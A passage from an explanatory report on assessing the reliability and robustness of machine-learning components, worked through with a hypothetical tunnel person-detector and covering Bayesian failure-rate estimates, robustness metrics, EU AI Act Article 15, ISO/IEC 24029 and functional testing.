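This calculation is the tunnel sum with many more terms. Robustness evidence improves on a plain test because the classifier may get a picture right but get slightly altered versions of it wrong. For example, if the detector finds a man in a grey jacket in a picture, a plain test counts this as a success. If the detector misses him in 3% of slightly altered versions, the cell containing that picture has a failure probability of 0.03 in the model. If one input in 10,000 falls in that cell, it adds 3 in a million to the total.

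The estimate is reliable only if the alterations resemble changes that occur in real use. Random pixel noise, for example, is easy to generate but doesn't change a picture the way smoke does.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on standard collections of small images. On two-dimensional synthetic data, the cells can cover every possible input. This is impossible for images, because a handwritten digit in the MNIST collection has 784 pixels, and merely splitting each pixel's range in half would give about 10^236 cells. The assessor can therefore examine only cells around the available samples, and has to estimate how often such inputs occur from a compressed description of the images. The estimate then provides little information about inputs unlike any in the sample, where the worst failures may be.

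They also applied the method to an autonomous underwater vehicle in simulation, with a network that detects objects. They give the vehicle's estimated failure probabilities only in a plot, not as numbers. The simulation shows that assessors can carry out the procedure for a component of a larger system. It is weaker evidence that the estimate would be right at sea, because whoever programs a simulation decides how often each situation arises.

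### A person detector in fog

More recent work often uses fewer, larger groups, which engineers can name and test. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain (the specified conditions under which a system is designed to work) into situations such as "rain at night". For each situation, it counts successes and failures and records how uncertain the resulting estimate is. With n observations and two possible outcomes, it sets the uncertainty at 2/(n + 2), which starts at 1 and shrinks as n grows. It then weights the situations by how often each occurs.

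Researchers first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates, and their estimates converged on the true rates. They then trained YOLOv12, an object detector, on the BDD100K collection of driving images and counted how many of the people in 10,000 further images it detected.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
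| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

These rates are for single still images, and some of the people in them are small and distant, so a tunnel detector that watches someone for several seconds should do much better. The differences between the rows are more useful than the rates themselves, because the overall figure, though based on almost 25,000 people, does not show that detection is worse in fog.

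The fog result is fairly strong evidence of a weakness, although Herd and colleagues treat it mainly as a reason to restrict use or collect more data because it rests on only 22 people. If fog made no difference and the 22 results were independent, the chance of the detector finding five or fewer of the people would be less than 1 in 10,000. The results may not be independent, however, because several of the 22 people may appear in the same picture.

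The weighted total was 65.3%, the same as the simple average, because the weights came from the same images. Its uncertainty was about 21 times as large as the simple average's. A road with more fog than the image collection would have a lower total.

The method works badly where there are almost no data. The test images contained one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The estimated detection rate was 33%, mostly because the method starts by assuming 50%. The assessor also has to sort the observations correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately filed clear-day results under fog, even a small number of them visibly raised the estimate for fog. A tunnel provider that relied on a faulty smoke sensor to sort its footage would make the same mistake.

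### When nobody knows the mix

All of these calculations need an operational profile, which the provider usually has to guess before the system goes on sale. The guess can greatly affect the result. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another in an experiment for *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). A user whose work was 90% the easier kind would get correct answers 87% of the time, and one whose work was 90% the harder kind would get them 59% of the time. These mixes are illustrative, as were those in the experiment, because nobody had measured what real users ask.

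The obvious remedy is to keep a log, but a short log leaves a lot of doubt. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses teams of language-model agents, handles this with the imprecise Dirichlet model. Instead of starting from one belief about the mix, the assessor starts from every possible mix and fixes only how much weight the starting belief carries against the data. If that weight is s, and m of the M logged demands are of a given kind, the estimated share of that kind lies between

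m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s).

In its first year, the tunnel operator might log 20 people on the carriageway, two of them in smoke or glare. With s = 2, the estimated share in smoke or glare lies between 9% and 18%, and the miss rate lies between 0.0014 and 0.0022. The provider's limit of 0.002 falls inside that range, so the provider can't yet tell whether the detector meets it. Both ranges reflect only the choice of starting belief. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the true share, based on two cases in 20, extends up to about 32%.

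A provider can avoid some of this difficulty by stating the mix as a condition of use. It could publish the two miss rates and say that its overall figure holds only if smoke or glare affects at most 15% of people on the carriageway. The operator would then have to check the condition, which would take a long time at 20 people a year. Work from 2025 and 2026 has given assessors better ways to express this kind of ignorance, but they still need data about use.

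### Tests that resemble each other

The 3/n bound holds only if the tests are independent, but real tests come in batches. If the provider stages 50 crossings on each of 60 nights, it has 3,000 results, but all the crossings on one night share the same dirt on the lens, damp on the road and perhaps actors. In the extreme case where each night's conditions determine every result, the provider has only 60 independent tests, and the upper limit on the miss rate is almost 5% instead of 0.1%.

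Operational data have the same problem. Salako and Muhammad count each decision by a car's safety monitor as one demand, but concede that independence is "only approximate, at best", since one decision follows closely on another. They therefore vary the assumption and check how much confidence remains. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites work from 2023 and 2024 on estimating reliability from tests that may be correlated. A tunnel provider can also spread its tests over more nights. Five crossings a night over 600 nights would be much better evidence than 50 a night over 60, but would take nearly two years, and the provider would want to sell the detector sooner.

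### Failures too rare to test for

With 20 people on the carriageway each year, 2,995 demands would take 150 years to occur in ordinary operation. Staging them is feasible, because at five minutes each they would take about 250 hours, or some 60 nights with a four-hour closure. A target of one miss in a million would need three million staged crossings, which would take more than 28 years of testing around the clock.

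Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about aircraft, which should fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. Testing for a billion hours would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies on test. Even a billion hours without a catastrophic failure would by itself give only about an even chance of another billion without one.

Aircraft do meet such targets, so the confidence must come from somewhere else. Engineers examine the design and how it was built, and conclude that it probably contains few or no faults. A feasible amount of testing then adds to that confidence.

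Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to estimate a failure rate. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with test results. Few assessors can justify a complete prior for a new system. In the conservative version, the assessor specifies only the beliefs they can defend, then assumes the least favourable prior consistent with them.

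For example, an assessor may be 90% confident, before any of these tests, that the detector misses at most 1 person in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts that 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, the limit that the provider wants to show. After n clean crossings, the assessor's confidence that the miss rate is no more than 1 in 1,000 is at least

0.9 × 0.9999^n ÷ (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n).

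This calculation reaches 95% confidence after 830 crossings, compared with 2,995 for the simple bound. The saving comes entirely from the assessor's initial 90% confidence. If the assessor begins only 50% confident, the calculation needs 3,270 crossings, more than the simple bound requires.

The argument therefore depends on whether anyone can justify the 90% for a neural network. Salako and Muhammad list possible grounds, including the rigour of the development process, independent test results, robustness analyses and experience with similar systems. They recommend using formal methods to turn expert judgement into probabilities, and checking whether other defensible values would change the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby are more sceptical. In their view, confidence in conventional software comes from understanding its internal workings, and engineers can't at present understand a trained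 network well enough. For example, a team that follows a strict development process may still not know why its detector misses people in orange jackets.

Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a way to spread the burden over time, called bootstrapping. A new type of system needs to be safe through its first year, when few copies are running. They say that with prior confidence of 95%, n hours without failure support a prediction of about 10n more without failure. Testing for 10,000 hours could therefore cover a first year of 100,000 hours across all copies, and that year's record would support a longer prediction for the next. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has objected to bootstrapping that rests on testing and accumulated experience alone, but accepts it where there is justified confidence beforehand. The method exposes early users to a higher estimated risk than later ones, which Bloomfield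 and Rushby consider ethical as long as the risk is acceptable from the start.

### One failure, and a log that leaves out the type

Salako and Muhammad examine how a single failure affects a conservative assessment. In their example, the assessor begins 90% confident that a car's safety monitor makes no more than about one error in nine billion decisions. The monitor runs without failure for long enough to make the assessor 95% confident that it meets a less demanding limit, but then it fails once.

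How far confidence can recover after an error depends partly on how much detail the log records. If the log records only that an error occurred, a finite number of further successes is enough to restore the 95% confidence. If it also records whether the error was a missed danger or a false alarm, an assessor with the same prior beliefs may never regain any confidence.

More information leads to less confidence here because the assessor has set a minimum only for the total error rate. A very sceptical assessor could believe that a good monitor makes false alarms but practically never misses a danger. One recorded miss would then prove that the monitor isn't good. The assessor can't see such a miss in the vague log, so a conservative calculation based on that log can still be dangerously optimistic. Confidence can recover if the assessor can justify a small minimum rate for each type of error.

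Such a low target is far below what a tunnel provider could verify by testing, but the practical lesson is easy to apply. A tunnel log should record whether each error was a missed person or a false alarm, along with the software version and the visibility, because an entry like "Detector error, 02:14" is almost useless without those details.

### Evidence from outside the model

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can show that a neural network has a very low failure rate. They therefore recommend surrounding the AI component with simpler systems that check it or act when it fails, and that engineers can analyse by conventional means. The provider can then make a strong claim about the whole system with only a weak claim about the network.

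In the tunnel, the laser scanners could serve as a second detector. If the cameras and the scanners each miss 1 person in 100 in smoke, and their misses are independent, both miss the same person only once in 10,000. The provider could support each component rate with 299 crossings in smoke without a miss, far fewer than the 29,956 it would need to support the combined rate directly. But thick smoke scatters laser light and also hides people from cameras. If it causes all the misses in both detectors, the combined rate is still 1 in 100. To find out, the provider would have to test both together in smoke, which brings back some of the testing that measuring them separately was meant to avoid.

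### When the evidence gets old

Even with conservative Bayesian methods, test results go out of date when the detector or the tunnel changes. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that bootstrapping also assumes the future will be like the past, and that software updates and changes in the surroundings need separate attention.

Herd and colleagues propose updating the failure rate estimates with data from operation. They also propose running a component in "shadow mode", in which it processes real inputs but controls nothing, so its mistakes are harmless. If it is unclear which situation the system was in, the system divides the observation between the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if it assigns a probability of 80% to smoke and 20% to clear air, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in smoke and 0.2 of a miss in clear air.

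This works well for a fleet of cars that pass thousands of pedestrians a day, but the tunnel detector has too few demands for it. At a miss rate of 0.00145 and 20 people a year, the operator would expect one miss in about 34 years. After the change in the mix of conditions, it would expect one in about 15 years. The operator could not detect that difference by waiting for misses, even if it found every one. Within weeks, however, it can measure the share of time with smoke or glare, and within a few years it can measure how many people get out of their cars in those conditions. A provider that has a separate miss rate for each condition can then use the new shares to recalculate the overall rate and see that the detector no longer meets its limit, long before the first miss.

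## How is robustness measured?

The miss rates for clear air and for smoke cover only the conditions the provider tested. Neither figure applies if the smoke gets thicker than in the tests or a camera starts to shake on a loose bracket. Robustness is how well a system keeps its performance under disturbances like these. Researchers measure it in several ways, and a model that ranks first on one measure can rank last on another.

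### Robustness of what, and to what?

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which disturbances.

The choice of aspect matters because some are very easy to keep stable. Suppose people are on the tunnel's carriageway for a total of 100 minutes a year. A detector that never raises an alarm then classifies 99.98% of the video correctly, and smoke does not change that figure. The detector is extremely robust when judged by accuracy, even though it misses everyone. In a less extreme case, the provider makes the detector more sensitive whenever the picture is poor. The miss rate in smoke stays at 1 in 2,000, but false alarms rise from 10 to 200 a year. The detector is then robust to smoke in terms of misses but not false alarms.

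Tamponi and colleagues show how much the choice of disturbance matters by comparing two published studies of neural networks that look for disease in medical images. One study tested a kidney cancer detector against six kinds of deliberate attack. The other trained a tuberculosis detector on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and also tested it on American ones. Both reported the same performance measure before and after the disturbance, but neither result would help a hospital worried about the other problem. Which disturbances matter depends on the use, the data and the type of model; for a camera in a tunnel, for example, exhaust grime is a more likely problem than snow.

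### Accuracy under graded disturbances

The most direct measurement is to disturb the test pictures at increasing strength and record how much accuracy falls. If A(s) is the accuracy at strength s, and s = 0 means no disturbance, then

drop(s) = A(0) − A(s).

If the detector finds a person in 98% of single frames in clear air, 95% in thin smoke, 85% in medium smoke and 60% in thick smoke, the drops from clear air are 3, 13 and 38 percentage points. These figures are estimates, because they depend on the test pictures and on how the tester produced the smoke. They also may not hold for smoke densities that weren't tested.

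Awadid and Robert's *On Assessing ML Model Robustness* describes how the French research programme Confiance.ai turns this measurement into a test. Engineers set the largest acceptable deviation for a given strength of disturbance, such as a drop of at most 10 points in medium smoke. If the model narrowly fails, they can reduce the strength until it passes to find how much disturbance it tolerates. Engineers have tried the process on tasks such as inspecting welds, but the results are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well it worked.

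A small drop can also make a mediocre model look good. In *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), an image classifier called ResNet-18 gets 69.2% of ordinary photographs right and 32.9% of photographs with added noise, blur or weather effects. A version trained for robustness gets 67.4% and 36.8%. Its drop is smaller, at 30.6 points instead of 36.3, but it is worse on ordinary photographs. The better choice depends on the operational profile. If q is the share of disturbed pictures in use, the two versions are equally accurate when

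69.2 − 36.3q = 67.4 − 30.6q,

which gives q ≈ 0.32. The robust version is better only if more than about a third of the pictures are disturbed.

### The smallest change that causes an error

Another approach is to look for the smallest change to a picture that makes the model change its answer. The size of this change is the adversarial distance. For a model f and a picture x, it is

d(x) = min ‖r‖ such that f(x + r) ≠ f(x),

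where r is the change to the pixels and ‖r‖ is its size. One common choice for the size is the largest change to any single pixel.

Testers can't try every possible r, so they use attack algorithms, which alter the picture step by step in a direction likely to cause an error. Any successful attack gives a guaranteed upper bound on the smallest change that causes an error, since the smallest can't be larger than one that already works. For safety, however, the provider would like a lower bound, a distance within which no change can cause an error.

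Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tried to find both bounds. They used two neural networks of the same design, both trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Only one was also trained on randomly altered pictures. Their attack stops as soon as the network's answer changes, whereas many attacks in a popular software toolbox use their full allowance and so overestimate the distance.

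A conventional test would hardly distinguish the two networks. When an attack could change every pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, the ordinary network got 0% of the pictures right and the one with extra training got 1.4%. But the extra training had doubled the mean distance, from about 1.3 steps to 2.6. The conventional test didn't show this because both networks had mostly failed well before 8 steps. The difference would hardly reassure the tunnel provider, though, because an intruder who can change pixels by one step can probably change them by three.

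Siedel and colleagues estimated the lower bound with a method called CLEVER. It samples random points around a picture, measures how steeply the model's output changes at each, and estimates the steepest slope nearby. Dividing the margin by which the model favors the right answer by this slope gives a distance within which the answer should not change. For the network trained on altered pictures, 54% of these lower bounds were wrong, because an attack succeeded at a smaller distance. The average lower bound was also higher than the average upper bound.

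Siedel and colleagues suspect that training on random alterations made the network smooth at the random points where CLEVER samples, but not everywhere else. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) had already described a similar failure. A CLEVER score is an estimate, so a provider would be wrong to report it as a guaranteed safe distance.

### The share of cases with a proof

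Formal methods can sometimes prove that no change within a given distance alters the answer for a particular picture. Testers then report the certified accuracy, which *MRCert* (2026) defines as

certified accuracy = (cases both correct and proved stable) ÷ (all test cases).

MRCert concerns changes confined to a patch of the picture, such as a printed pattern on someone's jacket. Other methods allow a small change to every pixel.

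A model may be stable on a picture even if the method fails to prove it, so the certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of test pictures that are safe. The share that survives an attack is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on more pictures. If the provider can prove stability for 600 of 1,000 test pictures and an attack succeeds on 150, the true share is between 60% and 85%. Both figures apply only to those 1,000 pictures. Extending them to future pictures, such as those of the next person who walks into the tunnel, again takes statistics and a representative sample.

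A low certified share may reflect a weak proof method rather than a fragile model. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) tested networks that estimate how far a handwritten digit has been rotated. At the same distance, one method certified accurate answers for 95% of cases, another for 39% and a third for 2%. Each method used the noise setting that suited it best, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the proof method. Still, a provider who had tried only the weakest method might have abandoned a usable model.

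As with miss rates, an average can hide a poorly protected group. *GF-Score* (2026) identifies two image classifiers whose average score for certified robustness is positive but whose score for at least one class of object is zero.

### The probability of failure under random disturbance

A model may be vulnerable to a few very unusual changes that would almost never occur by accident. Probabilistic robustness measures how often random changes cause an error. If y is the right answer and δ is a random disturbance from a stated distribution, the failure probability for picture x is

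p(x) = P(f(x + δ) ≠ y).

Robustness for a picture x is 1 − p(x), and testers average this value over many pictures. The Reliability Assessment Model uses such estimates for its cells.

The simplest way to estimate p(x) is to draw many disturbances and count the errors. The 3/n rule for clean test runs also applies here, so 3,000 disturbances without an error are evidence that the failure probability for that picture is below about 0.1%. The disturbances are independent because a computer draws them separately, and they cost far less than staged crossings.

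Testers can estimate the probability of very rare failures in stages. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), following earlier work by Webb and colleagues, defines a margin that compares the model's highest score for a wrong answer with its score for the right one. An error occurs when the wrong answer's score is at least as high. The tester can first find the 10% of disturbances that come closest to an error, then sample similar ones and keep the closest 10% of those, and so on. If reaching an error takes six stages, the estimated probability of an error is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and the tester has needed far fewer than a million samples.

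All of these are estimates that depend on the assumed distribution. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) tested ResNet-18 on images of bowel tissue. Its average probability of giving the right answer was 77% when they varied the colour saturation, but only 40% when they added motion blur. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) criticises the usual practice of fixing a distribution in advance, and instead optimises it using data, which gives a more cautious figure. A tunnel provider who assumed that cameras never shake would get a good score, but it would not show how the system performs when a loose bracket makes a camera shake.

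### Where the rankings disagree

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, provides the most useful comparison of these measures. The table shows four versions of ResNet-18 tested on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack combines strong attacks. The random noise changes each pixel by up to about 8 of 255 brightness steps.

| Training | Correct without disturbance | Correct under AutoAttack | Correct answers that survive random noise | Correct under random noise, all pictures |
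|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 92.6% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 93.3% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 86.1% |
| CLP | 81.47% | 49.05% | 99.53% | 81.1% |

AT-PR and CLP both use attacks during training, and AT-PR chooses them to reduce random failures as well. CLP does best under AutoAttack, while AT-PR does best on probabilistic robustness, which Zhang and colleagues calculate only for images the model originally classified correctly.

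They exclude the other pictures because a model that sticks to a wrong answer isn't robust in any useful sense. But excluding them hides the accuracy a model lost in training. The last column includes those pictures by multiplying the first and third columns of figures, so every initial error counts as a failure. By this measure, CLP ranks last and the network trained with random noise ranks first. Under mild, accidental noise, the two models with no resistance to AutoAttack give the most correct answers.

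Stronger noise changes the order again. At about 31 brightness steps, the same calculation gives 45% for ordinary training, 66% for training with random noise, 82% for AT-PR and 77% for CLP. The result also depends on the shape of the noise. At this nominal strength, the ordinary network keeps 47% of its correct answers if the noise is uniform, but only 31% if it follows a bell curve.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training against attacks generally improves probabilistic robustness "for free". Their data support this for correctly classified pictures, but the training also lowers accuracy, so the system in the tunnel could miss people on clear days.

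Two measures of the same general kind can also disagree. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares two ways of testing models against attacks and finds a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Nearly all the models failed under AutoAttack, so the few that had been trained against attacks rose to the top of the overall ranking. *GF-Score* reports a rank correlation of 0.66 between a certified score and a public ranking based on attacks, or 0.87 after calibration.

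### Robustness in Article 15

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Under paragraph 4, they must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Providers may use redundancy, such as a back-up camera.

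Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, note that "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" seem to set different standards. They resolve the conflict by using the second, stricter phrase to define "appropriate" robustness, taking account of the system's purpose, the state of the art and the other requirements. This reading is sensible, but the PRBench results show that it would be hard to apply. No version of ResNet-18 in the table is as resilient as possible to every disturbance, and the versions that resisted attacks better were less accurate. The provider would still have to decide which disturbances matter most.

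Nolte and colleagues also interpret robustness under paragraph 4 as covering problems with unintentional causes, and cybersecurity under paragraph 5 as covering deliberate manipulation. Adversarial distance would then mainly be evidence about cybersecurity, although Siedel and colleagues think it is relevant to both requirements. The tunnel provider can use the same test in both parts of its documentation, as long as it doesn't present resistance to attacks as proof that the detector works in smoke.

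Another criticism is that the Act regulates systems while most robustness research tests models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the provider must assess the components individually and then combine the results. A detector that fails when the lens is dirty could still be part of a robust system if another camera covers the same stretch of road, or if software detects the dirt and alerts the control room. A system with a very robust model can also fail because the video link fails.

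The Act also leaves the accuracy metric to the provider. Testers often measure robustness by how much accuracy falls, so a provider could choose a metric that falls very little, as with the detector that never raises an alarm. Nolte and colleagues name "robustness hacking" as a subject for future research.

The Act does not define "consistent" performance or "lifecycle". Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance over time could count as consistency. That would need a further condition, because low variance does not guarantee good performance. A detector that always misses half the people has no variance, while one that improves from missing 1 person in 100 to 1 in 500 has some.

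### Systems that learn from their own output

Paragraph 4 requires providers of systems that keep learning after they are sold to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

Suppose the tunnel detector adds every frame in which it finds a person to its training data. Of 1,000 frames that show people, 800 are in clear air and 200 in smoke. The detector finds the person in 90% of the clear frames and 50% of the smoky ones, so it adds 720 clear frames and 100 smoky ones. Smoke makes up 20% of the real cases but only 12% of the new training data. If the next version gets worse in smoke as a result, it will collect even fewer smoky frames. The provider can break this loop by having people check a random sample of footage, including footage that raised no alarm.

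Nolte and colleagues note that models that don't keep learning can also be part of a feedback loop, because their outputs change the surroundings. If false alarms keep stopping traffic inside the tunnel, more drivers may get out between queuing vehicles, where the cameras can't see them well. Paragraph 4 does not explicitly cover such loops, but the provider may still have to deal with them to keep accuracy consistent under paragraph 1.

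### What the ISO/IEC 24029 series offers

ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, have a series of documents on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 covers formal methods, which can provide proofs but need a precise specification of the expected behaviour. In December 2025, the two bodies circulated a draft of Part 3, on statistical methods (ISO/IEC, 2025).

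The draft requires developers to specify the disturbances, starting from the system's intended domain of use, and to justify a threshold before the assessment. This fits the Act's rule that providers test against thresholds they set beforehand. The threshold can be a maximum drop in performance, a maximum share of failed tests or a maximum probability of failure. Developers must test disturbances separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. For the tunnel, that would mean testing smoke, headlights, and smoke with headlights shining through it.

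ISO/IEC rightly caution that estimates like CLEVER's should be used only to compare models, never as an absolute assessment of one model. In the experiment by Siedel and colleagues, CLEVER ranked the two networks correctly, even though many of its bounds were wrong.

The draft also requires developers to collect representative data regularly during operation and check it against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. If a network keeps learning, they must test each updated version on both the new and the previous data. These tests would show whether the tunnel detector had become worse at something it used to do well, but they would not reveal the feedback loop if both sets of data came only from frames in which the detector had found someone.

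Before this draft appeared, Tamponi and colleagues doubted that one general document could be specific enough. They propose adding standards for particular fields, each with a list of relevant disturbances, and a shared repository that providers and standards bodies keep up to date. The draft supports much of their concern. It covers only neural networks and sets no numerical limits, so two makers of tunnel detectors could both follow it while one tested thick smoke and the other tested slight changes in brightness. Following it would also not by itself give a presumption of conformity with the Act. That requires a harmonised European standard, and the one on accuracy and robustness is still a draft.

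### Pixel changes and real smoke

A common objection is that small mathematical disturbances have little to do with smoke, glare or a dirty lens. For example, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a reflective vest might have a brightness of 0.9. If grey smoke with a brightness of 0.5 hides half of the light from the vest, the pixel falls to 0.7. That is a change of 51 out of 255 brightness steps, more than six times the 8 steps that many tests allow. A proof of robustness to changes of up to 8 steps therefore does not cover this smoke.

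Larger artificial disturbances, such as synthetic fog, are closer to real conditions, but not always close enough. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, person, car and so on. They compared how the models performed on artificially disturbed pictures and on real photographs taken in bad conditions.

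| Artificial disturbance | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 types | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues consider artificial disturbances a reliable stand-in because the average correlation is high. For a tunnel, the individual rows matter more. Performance in artificial fog accounted for only about 12% of the variation in performance in real fog (0.349²), and performance in artificial frost predicted it better. Even a high correlation only shows that the same models tend to do well in both tests. If every model lost exactly twice as much accuracy in real fog as in artificial fog, the correlation would be perfect, but a provider that checked its threshold with artificial fog would underestimate the loss by half.

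Providers can build disturbances for robustness tests from the operational design domain. ISO/IEC describe this as a top-down process in which developers divide the domain into conditions, such as weather and lighting, and derive disturbances from each. Awadid and Robert describe tools that link image effects to physical causes, for example motion blur to camera vibration and missing lines of pixels to sensor failure.

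For smoke, a simple physical model gives each pixel's new brightness as

t × original brightness + (1 − t) × smoke brightness, with t = e^(−kd),

where k is the density of the smoke and d the distance to the object. At a density of 0.02 per metre, 67% of the light from a person 20 metres away gets through, but only 14% from a person 100 metres away. Adding the same random noise to every pixel could not reproduce that difference.

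The provider can then measure robustness by smoke density. It can plot accuracy against k, find the lowest density at which the detector misses a given person, and estimate the probability of a miss by sampling densities from the tunnel's air-quality records. If a verification tool can handle the formula, the provider might also prove that the detector finds the person at every density up to some limit. The proof would not cover swirling smoke or light scattered from headlights, because the formula leaves them out.

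Real tests are therefore still necessary, but the provider doesn't need a separate set. It already has to stage 299 crossings in smoke or glare to support its miss rate in those conditions. It can film the crossings in smoke, measure the smoke's density, and compare the detector's results with its results on pictures with artificial smoke of the same density. If real smoke causes twice the drop in accuracy, the artificial test is too easy and the provider has to correct it.

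The list of disturbances will also be incomplete at first. ISO/IEC pair the top-down process with a bottom-up one, in which developers add disturbances they find in field data. For example, few developers would initially list a spider's web across the lens, lit at night by the camera's infrared lamp. After the first false alarm, the provider can photograph the web and test the detector on pictures with webs of different thickness.

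## What do functional tests show?

A functional test checks whether the system meets a stated requirement on a chosen input, and the system passes or fails. A robustness test instead measures how far performance falls as smoke thickens or a lens gets dirty. A provider can document hundreds of passed functional tests, but what they prove depends on how the testers chose the inputs.

### Building a test

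A functional test needs a requirement, an input, an expected result and a criterion for passing. One test of the tunnel system might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Requirement | When a person is on the carriageway, the system closes the tunnel within three seconds |
| Test input | An actor in dark clothing crouches behind a parked car in thin smoke |
| Expected result | The signals at both entrances turn red |
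| Pass criterion | Red within three seconds in all five repetitions |

As with the thresholds in Article 9, the tester should write down the pass criterion before the test.

Testers can start choosing inputs by describing what varies in use. Stuart Reid, who convenes the international working group on software testing standards, calls this description a test model. For the tunnel, it could list four postures (walking, standing, crouching and lying), five levels of visibility and ten camera zones. Testing every combination once takes 4 × 5 × 10 = 200 scenarios.

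Reid also wants testers to put more effort into the parts of a system where failure is more likely or would do more harm. Faults tend to cluster, so if the detector misses someone lying beside a wheel, the tester should next try someone lying under a bumper.

### When the right answer is hard to state

In conventional software, the expected result usually follows from a specification. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers often turn to machine learning because the problem is too complex to formulate by hand. The tester then has no complete specification.

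People can disagree even about whether "a person is on the carriageway", for example when a driver sits sideways in an open car door with one foot on the road, or a worker stands inside a signposted lane closure. The provider needs a written rule for such cases and at least two people who apply it to the test footage independently. If they disagree about 3% of the clips, a measured error rate of 1% means little until someone has settled the disagreements.

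Testers can sometimes find errors without labelling clips by checking a relation between two outputs. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. For example, slightly darkening a clip should not change whether the detector raises an alarm. If the two answers differ for 40 of 10,000 clips, at least 40 of the 20,000 answers are wrong.

A detector that never raises an alarm would pass this test, so relations can only supplement tests with known answers. The tester also has to check that the relation is true. For example, if the detector is supposed to ignore people on a walkway to the right of the road, mirroring a clip puts them on the left, where the detector may be right to raise an alarm.

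### Why 200 passes give no failure rate

If the detector passes all 200 scenarios, the tester still cannot conclude that its miss rate in real use is below 1.5%. The bound for failure-free tests would give that figure for 200 crossings drawn at random from real use, but the tester spread the scenarios evenly over all the combinations, while real people are concentrated in a few.

Suppose 30% of the people who get onto the road stand beside a broken-down car, in clear air, in the camera zone at the top of a long climb, but only one of the 200 tests covers that combination. A detector that misses a third of these people will pass that test two times in three, yet it misses at least 10% of everyone who gets onto the road. The true miss rate could also be far below 1.5%, since many of the scenarios are harder than ordinary use. Reid writes that a pass shows that the feature worked "for that set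 of test inputs in that test environment".

The list of passes is even weaker evidence if the provider kept retraining the detector until it passed. The retraining may have fixed the underlying weakness, or the detector may have learned to handle those 200 scenes and little else.

But chosen tests are much better than random ones at finding faults. Suppose 1 in 100 people on the carriageway is lying down, and the detector misses 30% of them. Ten tests with an actor lying down have a 97% chance of exposing the fault. A random sample of 299 crossings would include only about three people lying down and have about a 59% chance of exposing it. A provider therefore needs both kinds of test, but should keep the results separate, because adding 200 chosen scenarios to 299 random crossings does not make a random sample of 499.

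### Testing again after a change

A regression test repeats an earlier test on a new version of a system to check that what worked before still works. Regression tests matter most after retraining, which can affect the whole network.

An updated system can pass more scenarios in total and still fail some that the old version passed. If the old detector passed 190 of the 200 scenarios and the new one passes 194, the update may have fixed seven failures and introduced three. If all three involve people lying in smoke, the provider has a good reason to hold the update back. The provider should compare the versions scenario by scenario and decide in advance which new failures would block a release.

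Regression tests work best with fixed inputs, because otherwise a different result might come from the input rather than the update. But developers who see the same 200 scenarios after every update will gradually fit the detector to them, so the provider also needs fresh data to estimate how well the new version will do in use.

### TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue

The testing company TÜV AUSTRIA has built an audit scheme around this need for fresh, random data. It began work with Johannes Kepler University Linz in 2019, and *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) presented the first version, which focused on low-risk uses of supervised learning. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes the current version. The scheme's Trusted AI catalogue covers secure software development, ethics and data privacy, and functional requirements, which range from defining the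 task to monitoring the system in operation.

In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) require a precise definition of where the system will be used, minimum performance requirements derived from the risks, and a statistical test on independent random samples.

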